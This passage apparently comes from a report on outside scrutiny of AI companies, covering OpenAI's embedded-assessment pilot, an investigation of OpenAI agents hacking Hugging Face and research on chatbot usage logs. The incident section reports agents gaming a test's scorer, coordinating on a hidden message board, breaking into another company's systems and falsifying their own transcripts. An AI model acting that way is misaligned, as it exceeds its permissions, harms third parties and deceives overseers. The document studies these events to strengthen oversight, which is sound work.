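On 22 September, between the two promises, OpenAI published a document on what it wanted from outside assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document rests on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be tested against evidence, and it should specify the risks and conditions it covers. A safety case combines such claims into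 a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity, and it must state any remaining uncertainty and risk.

OpenAI wants assessors to check its safety cases from training through public release, with different assessors taking different parts. They would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI also wants them to attack its safeguards using "grey box" access, which falls between black-box and white-box access, and to test whether those safeguards stop a model from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

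Eight days later, Apollo Research published its own principles, which propose a similar design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the result publicly. Apollo focuses on scheming, where a model covertly works against its developer to pursue unintended goals. Building assessments around claims would help with Cotra's complaint that AI companies rarely say anything precise enough to refute. But the company writes the claims, so risks they don't cover may get no attention. OpenAI partly anticipates this problem, writing that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed", but they can do that only if they can look beyond the evidence for the claims.

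OpenAI's document also gives companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers routinely allow this delay because publishing an unfixed vulnerability helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a safety case was wrong, because nobody can exploit that finding. By the time the public hears of it, the company may also be able to describe the problem as already solved.

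### The four assessors

The pilot's assessors are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
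|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
| Staff | Six | — | — | — |
| Subject | Whether models covertly subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; probably also a test of monitoring | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Data opened | At first, selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models (at least one internal-only) with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | Model internals |
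| Payment | — | None, under METR's standing policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | — |
| Intended audience | The public, through two reports | — | OpenAI and the public; OpenAI's safety committee gets the full version | Mainly OpenAI's researchers |
| Publication terms | OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | — | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses |

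Apollo has the most ambitious assignment, which is to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI on related questions. One result was that, as training progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader wanted over what users asked for. The relationship has therefore already produced findings unfavourable to OpenAI, which is some evidence that it has not made Apollo uncritical.

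METR's assignment is narrower but deeper. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitors missed. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI selected the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more.

Transluce will study OpenAI's tests more than its models. A good score on a deception test means little if the test is poor, and outsiders can rarely see enough of a company's test to judge its quality.

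Unlike the other three assessors, Goodfire is producing work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and he is right. He also relays a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but the pilot is more accurately described as having three outside assessors and one contractor.

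### Better terms than in 2025

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers had to submit their work for written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI's confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models and even the terms of the contract. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers did publish, including METR and Apollo. But readers of their reports had no way to know what the testers had wanted to include.

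The 2026 terms are a large improvement. They let Transluce control its own text and describe the agreement, including what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1.

Payment arrangements may have changed less. In 2025 OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors regardless of the results, and some declined. Transluce has declined payment for this pilot, but like METR at Anthropic, it needs OpenAI's computing power to do the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cooling-off periods, a subject on which Bak-Coleman found AEF-1's checklist too lax.

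### The clauses that leave OpenAI in control

OpenAI chose the organisations, and it must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These grounds are narrower than a free veto, and a company would reasonably want some such check before giving outsiders access to its unreleased models. Still, OpenAI could use the confidentiality ground to exclude a researcher who has a history of speaking out about a former employer. Transluce has promised to report which of its requests for access OpenAI declined, but it has not promised to report which staff OpenAI rejected.

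Requests for more access work in a similar way. Transluce can ask at any time, and OpenAI decides. An investigator usually needs a particular record because something looked wrong, so the company can learn from the request where the investigator is looking before it decides whether to grant access.

Apollo's redaction clause bars OpenAI from requesting a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful but limited, because most evidence from inside an AI company is confidential in some sense, so OpenAI will nearly always have a permitted reason to request a cut. The clause also lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove evidence behind its conclusions. Apollo will therefore probably publish conclusions with some of the supporting evidence missing, as happened with METR's assessment of Anthropic.

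Transluce may publish results only on released models. If it finds that an internal model deceives its users, and OpenAI responsibly decides not to release that model, the result stays private. The worse a model behaves, then, the less likely the public is to read about it. OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts included a similar restriction on models still unreleased at the proposed publication date. Apollo argues that some of the worst risks arise while staff are using a model internally, but Transluce could not publish findings about those risks unless the model was released.

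Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. If Transluce has a disagreement with OpenAI, it first raises it with its contact there, then with executives and the committee, though it can also go to the committee directly. Transluce calls the committee independent, and the committee may well overrule managers, but it is part of the organisation being assessed. Under the agreement as Transluce describes it, no outsider decides a dispute at any stage.

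### Talking to employees

Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If Apollo has the system's logs, it can verify the claim and publish it. If not, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the claim, and if OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule is defensible because people misremember and casual remarks are poor evidence. But it gives OpenAI the most control over facts that its employees know but nobody has recorded.

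OpenAI also keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. NPR reports that if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots."

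OpenAI replied that no standards currently exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Ahmad described the arrangement as "deep access" that included some of the company's most sensitive research tools and models.

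Ahmad's description may be accurate, and the point about standards is partly right, because AEF-1, the Forum's letter and Apollo's principles are proposals that no company has to follow. But the critics were mostly judging OpenAI by Altman's own words. Transluce, which has no obvious reason to belittle its own project, says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

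Employees had another reason to be careful. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, accusing them of passing confidential material to an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, they denied mishandling sensitive information. In a 9 October post reported by CNBC, OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and denied firing them for raising safety concerns.

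The public statements do not show what the researchers shared, how sensitive it was, or whether they had permission to share it. People can disagree in good faith about what a confidentiality rule covers when colleagues work closely with outsiders. There is also no evidence that the dismissals shaped the terms of the pilot.

Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee thinking of approaching an assessor knows what happened to these three. The list of approved employees gives those on it the company's explicit permission to talk, which protects them better than an informal understanding would. Anyone else must expect OpenAI to hear about the conversation before it properly starts, and the people with the most worrying things to say may not be on the list.

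### What disclosing the limits can repair

Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency", and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as an essential part of the pilot. The right addresses the worst outcome in the hypothetical example of the 1,000 models, where readers trusted a report because they did not know that someone had interfered with it. It also gives OpenAI a reason to grant Apollo's requests, because Apollo may publish a refusal.

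Disclosing the limits on access does not give readers the missing evidence, and an assessor can disclose only the limits it knows about. It cannot report that OpenAI withheld a record if nobody mentioned that the record existed. The limits on conversation and Slack are therefore more serious than they first appear, because outsiders learn what to ask for from colleagues' informal discussions.

There will probably be arguments about how much an assessor may hint at internal-only results. Transluce can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. But if it wrote that including the internal-only results would make its view of OpenAI's tests much harsher, it would more or less reveal those results.

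The right also depends on an assessor's willingness to annoy the company it assesses, which Apollo soon showed. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen added that OpenAI was disappointed, and accused Apollo of trying to sway OpenAI's decisions while the two were still talking.

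Both statements may be accurate. Meinke was describing the full scope and Chen the initial access, and OpenAI's announcement had promised only "selected" models and checkpoints for the first stage, which could be read narrowly. But if Meinke's description holds for the whole pilot, Apollo could address at most the first of its four claims, and only for part of one model's training. It could not say whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

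Apollo had said beforehand that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo went ahead anyway, which is defensible for a first attempt as long as readers of its eventual reports remember the warning.

Chen's reply shows the risk of using the right. Apollo spoke up while it was still negotiating for access, and OpenAI treated the disclosure as a pressure tactic. It may have been a legitimate one, since publicity is almost the only leverage an assessor has when the company controls its access. An assessor with less money or a smaller reputation might have kept quiet.

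OpenAI has a large stake in the pilot's outcome. Faisal reports that it has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and has offered third-party assessment as the alternative. OpenAI was still in talks with Apollo on 5 December. Transluce's six weeks run until about mid-January. It plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but has not yet settled the details with OpenAI.

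## Incident records: the OpenAI and Hugging Face hacking incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI then let three outside researchers read the agents' records, which no law required it to do. Their report explains much that no outsider could have worked out alone, but OpenAI decided which dates it covered, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

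### Two companies' records of one attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software through one specific flaw. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe how agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents joined one message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

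Hugging Face had the records of the incident on its own servers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the incident began, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

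OpenAI had all the evidence that could explain the attack: the agents' transcripts with their chains of thought, the message board, the models and the training records. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution. This motive is more worrying because companies rely on such tests to decide whether a model is safe.

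### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days in its offices, but ended up spending six days there over three visits. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The agreement listed seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The effectiveness of its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope.

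OpenAI also limited the period covered to the days from 26 June to 13 July. It has said publicly that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The outside team could not check either claim.

Within those limits, access improved during the work. The team started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and had about 285 by the second visit. To test whether these were enough, it drew 100 random messages from the board and looked in its transcripts for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the team could trace only three of those to an agent in its set. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited the team back to see more.

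The final set had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them chosen by a simple search that the team could inspect. This time the team traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and estimated that it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

Other investigators should copy this check. A company's assurance that it has handed over everything is hard to verify, but here the team could use the message board as a separate list to compare the transcripts against. The check could still fail if the company were dishonest, since OpenAI also supplied the board.

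The extra visits also changed the findings. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which showed one command when the agent had run another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such changes. All the changes the team found were small tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. If the work had ended after two days as planned, the report would have relied on records the agents had tampered with, without warning readers.

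### What the team could not settle

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. The team could not run this model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either, because the company had cut off access to it after the incident. The team could therefore read what the model had done but not test what it would do in other circumstances.

Most transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the team gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered the other 5% of the attackers. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. Using a rival company's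 model would have been less awkward, but it would have meant showing OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

### Who could change the report

The team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, and the team paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context on how the main model was trained and used. The team stated that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the team's conclusions.

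OpenAI commented on the draft in four rounds, and some of its comments went beyond redactions. In response, the team made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. The team writes in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims.

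That is an unusually honest admission, though readers still cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

The outside report is 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, 26 August. The outside team had not seen that account beforehand, so publication on the same day doesn't show that METR endorsed it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, though CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI rather than writing an independent report for the public.

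A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praised the authors but said their work was not truly independent, because their access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI did not withdraw that goodwill. In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found new vulnerabilities. This suggests that OpenAI tolerates some criticism, but it doesn't show how much, because the August report was careful not to alienate the company.

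### The investigation METR had proposed

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. Under the proposal, as The Decoder describes it, companies should log these incidents systematically, and independent researchers should lead the investigation of the worst ones, or at least review it in depth. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, then trace the behaviour to its cause in training. The table compares the proposal with what the team got in August.

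| Question | Access it needs | What the team had in August |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do, and how did their reasoning change? | Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the main message board |
| How do staff explain what happened? | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run every model involved | Out of scope; the main model was unavailable |
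| How often did similar things happen during training? | Automated searches of the training data | Out of scope |
| Which parts of training caused the behaviour? | Experiments that remove some of the training data and measure the effect | Out of scope |
| Would the company's planned fixes address the cause? | Evidence about the cause and the fixes | Out of scope |

OpenAI's agreement thus covered most of the first half of METR's proposal and none of the second. Speed is a fair reason for this, since METR says that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. But other developers would need the second half most to avoid repeating the incident.

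METR's proposal also covers how investigators should share their findings. In August, the team sent OpenAI a fuller private report and published a redacted one, so OpenAI's competitors learned only what the public did.

The incident also strengthens Apollo Research's case against testing only a model's final version. OpenAI never intended to release the main model, so there would have been no final version to test. METR did evaluate Sol before its release, and published a summary on 26 June, less than two weeks before the ExploitGym runs began. But testing one released model gives little evidence of what it will do among a thousand other agents, most of them running on a different model.

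Earlier access alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's staff had full access and still took at least a week to notice.

### Questions from the Senate

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable information about what AI systems had done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). According to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026), Painter called the attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat on the test and said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. METR's report gives the number as tens of thousands. Painter also told senators that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating. According to METR's report, in the cases METR saw, agents that reasoned about altering their transcripts were trying to deceive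 the automated scorer, not people.

The subcommittee had invited Sam Altman, who declined to appear. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had already sent Altman 16 questions, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, and Senator Richard Blumenthal had written separately. A letter reproduced by Capitol Releases (2026), with the same deadline as Blumenthal's, includes a question about whether OpenAI restricted the information METR and Redwood could see. METR had answered much of that question in its report by listing what was out of scope.

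An invitation or a letter does not compel a company to hand over its logs. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of a crash investigation in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel AI companies to turn over evidence.

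### Reports that the law requires

Three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain safety incidents to state authorities. Developers have 15 days to report under California's SB 53, which is already in force, and will have 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws do not specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence the company must keep.

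Under SB 53 as enacted in 2025, the reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. The law gives researchers no right to see the reports or the logs behind them.

The Hugging Face incident did not trigger a report in California, where officials said it fell below the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, and a break-in at another company need not involve any of these. Whitford (2026) had identified the same gap in August in *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI notes that EU rules require neither an independent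 investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

The US federal government has begun to ask for more disclosure. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that a White House task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. These reports would go to federal officials and would not give researchers access to the logs.

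### Whether confidentiality is worth it

Confidential reporting may well bring more incidents to light. A company can easily keep quiet about a near miss that harmed nobody, and it has more reason to if the report could end up in court. Fear of a lawsuit is realistic, since Liu reports that a legal group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident in September, in a case OpenAI calls "completely without merit". GovAI therefore proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses while piloting a safe harbour, which would give companies some protection if they report early and candidly.

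This is a good argument for protecting a company's first account of what went wrong. It is a much weaker argument for keeping outside investigators away from the logs of a serious incident, because letting more people read the logs does not change what they contain. American aviation has long treated confidential accounts and investigations separately. Pilots can report near misses in confidence, while a federal board investigates crashes and publishes its findings.

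GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents to be compulsory. This would largely remove the worry in METR's footnote, since a company could not punish a harsh report by declining to invite anyone next time. It would also give companies a new reason not to keep damaging records, so GovAI's proposal to specify what data they must preserve is very important. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that the agents altered the messages, but they cannot rule it out.

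## Usage logs and paid model access for academic researchers

Researchers could use usage logs to study ordinary cases that incident records leave out, such as how often a chatbot gives bad legal advice. Academics rarely have access to those logs. Most rely on what companies publish about them, or pay to use the models and run their own tests. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of its logs, but much of the difficulty of doing outside research on logs remained even with a willing company.

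### How Clio studies conversations that nobody reads

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers' plans, so a company can't simply hand its logs to a university. Anthropic's solution is Clio, a system in which AI models do the reading. It works in steps, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, set out:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private information.
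2. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for answers with similar meanings. A standard algorithm then groups conversations whose embeddings are close together.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
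5. A further model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains something private.
6. Clio arranges what is left into a hierarchy, so that an analyst can start from broad categories and work down to narrow ones.

If several hundred people ask for help with letters to their creditors, the analyst sees a group with a title and a size, but a single person's request for help poisoning a relative doesn't appear at all.

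Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. They found no private data in the final output from 5,000 real conversations. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $48.81.

The privacy steps hinder safety research because they remove whatever is rare. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it cannot prove that a behaviour never occurs. When Anthropic's own safety staff investigate misuse, they run Clio without the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. That is reasonable, since somebody has to be able to ban the accounts, but the version safe enough to share with outsiders is less suited to finding dangerous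 behaviour than the one staff use.

### The ChatGPT study

OpenAI took a simpler approach in September 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Nobody on the team read any of the messages. One AI tool removed personal information, and five AI classifiers then labelled the messages, for example by topic and by whether they were for paid work.

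The team also compared messages from people in different occupations, using a separate sample of about 130,000 users. It made the comparison in a "clean room", where it could run only pre-approved queries that returned results for groups of at least 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*.

By July 2025 ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of use. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%.

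Harvard's ethics board approved the study, but six of the seven authors had an OpenAI affiliation, so the study was not an outside check on the company. More importantly, the team excluded users who gave their age as under 18, banned accounts, deleted conversations, people who had opted out of model training, and business customers. Most of these exclusions protect privacy, but they also remove some of the people most worth studying, such as children and the users OpenAI banned.

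Chatterji and colleagues describe the share of messages about relationships and personal reflection, 1.9%, as fairly small. At the June 2025 volume of 2.6 billion messages a day, that is about 50 million a day. Outsiders can calculate this because the paper gives the total, but they cannot find out how many of those messages came from people in crisis or what ChatGPT replied.

Outsiders can also read most of the instructions given to the classifiers and try them on public conversations. The team ran this test itself, but in a critique titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, the commentator Thoughtful Technologist objects that the test used only 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed. An outsider who got different results on public data still couldn't tell whether the published percentages were wrong, because the messages behind those percentages might be easier or harder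 to classify.

### The Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic publishes a recurring study of how people use Claude at work and elsewhere. For the June 2026 edition, it sampled conversations continuously instead of for a week at a time (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A new classifier labels what each conversation produced. It identified some output in 93% of them, most often an explanation (17%) or a document (15%).

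Some of these results can be checked against outside events. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. This expected rise is modest evidence that the topic labels work. The more abstract measures, such as how much autonomy Claude had on a scale from 1 to 5, cannot be checked against known dates in this way. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) measured Claude's success by asking Claude to assess it.

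The June edition also linked usage to a survey of about 9,700 users. People who handed whole tasks to Claude most often were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. This finding suits Anthropic's commercial interests, since it sells AI to do those tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that people who are already enthusiastic may delegate more. It also reports that the sample was unusual, with only 12% women and about 30% working in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic releases monthly aggregate usage data, but only Anthropic can link a person's survey answers to their conversations.

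The two companies' figures are hard to compare. Programming makes up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier Anthropic study put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Chatterji and colleagues think the gap comes partly from different users and partly from Anthropic counting only conversations that might involve an occupation. An outsider could settle this by running the same classifier on both sets of logs, but neither company allows it. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Stanford researcher Anka Reuel complains that "there is no independent source to corroborate" such company reports. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real AI conversations.

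### Public conversations

Researchers can already read the conversations in public datasets such as WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat. Anyone can therefore check whether a classifier labelled a conversation correctly, which nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can do with the companies' logs.

However, the conversations in WildChat and LMSYS are not typical of chatbot use. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both datasets and found that WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, while LMSYS had more users deliberately testing what a model could or would do. Programming was common in both, as it was on Claude. Researchers can safely use this data to study how to classify conversations, but probably not to estimate how many people rely on chatbots for medical advice.

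### Three outside studies of Claude's logs

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR conducted studies that each covered about 250,000 real conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote the questions, and Anthropic ran them through Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. The researchers received only the groups into which Clio sorted the conversations, with each group's summary and size.

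| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people divide work with AI | How people feel while using Claude | Time saved by coding agents |
| Source of conversations | Claude.ai | Claude.ai | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |
| Groups removed or redacted | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus all the results for one question | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in those groups | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
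| Write-up when Anthropic announced the results in August | Published | Unfinished | Unfinished |

The Stanford group found that in more than half of conversations, people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves.

Anthropic could review the write-ups for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and anything that would help people break its rules, but it otherwise had no say over the findings. The agreements let the researchers publish results that were inconvenient for the company. Anthropic also released the same output that the researchers received, so anyone can reanalyse it. These are better terms than OpenAI's outside testers had in 2025.

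Anthropic still controlled most of the rest of the process. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company chose groups that had expertise it lacked and with which it already had relationships. Anthropic paid for the runs, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what data to share. Most of the redactions for misuse concerned how users had got around Claude's safeguards. There is a good reason to withhold such instructions, but safety researchers would particularly want to see them.

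The hardest problem was writing good questions. Anthropic's staff revise theirs over weeks, because a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories and nobody can read the originals to catch the mistake. The outside groups couldn't revise theirs this way because each attempt would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's logs. Anthropic's staff would therefore probably get better answers to the same questions.

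Anthropic also warns that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Nobody had validated questions about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, and Oxford's study depends on those questions. METR had a better check available because it could compare Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of programmers. It found that the two were correlated.

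Claude tends to describe groups of conversations too negatively. For example, it may label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". When asked what went wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in nearly all of them. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include "nothing notable" as a possible answer, and not to use the open-ended groups to estimate how common a harm is. This advice is sound, but it leaves outsiders with a weak tool for disputing a company's claim that some harm is rare.

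### Privacy and the cost of scaling up

Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's output. The team failed, though it did link one group to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, outside researchers Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private facts from a local copy of Clio, and they argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort.

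This dispute matters for who gets access, because publishing more output and admitting more researchers both give an attacker more to work with. Some other systems offer mathematical privacy guarantees, which would make wider access easier to justify. Tamkin and colleagues found such guarantees hard to apply to Clio because it produces detailed written descriptions.

Computing costs are a minor obstacle by comparison. At Clio's 2024 price, analysing 250,000 conversations would cost about $122, although a study with many questions would cost more. Staff time is the larger expense because Anthropic reviewed every group by hand, and the company describes the pilot as slow and resource intensive. It has invited other researchers to express interest but has not committed to a larger programme. Researchers cannot require it to run one, whereas EU law gives vetted researchers a right to some data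 from large social media platforms.

### What a paying researcher gets

A researcher who pays for access to a model can choose the questions, ask them thousands of times and publish the answers without seeking permission. This is enough for many studies, but the access is black-box and often excludes the chain of thought.

The model may also change during the study. OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT several times since 2022, and it occasionally updates a model's weights and standing instructions. In April 2026 Anthropic admitted that Claude Code had recently got worse and blamed bugs, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Anyone who tested it during those weeks also measured the effects of the bugs, and nobody can repeat the test under the same conditions now that Anthropic has fixed the bugs.

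Academic work is also slow compared with model releases. Transformer describes a study in which researchers in New York and London examined how chatbots respond to delusional beliefs. Grok and Gemini were more likely than ChatGPT and Claude to encourage these beliefs. By the time the results appeared, companies had released newer models that the study did not cover.

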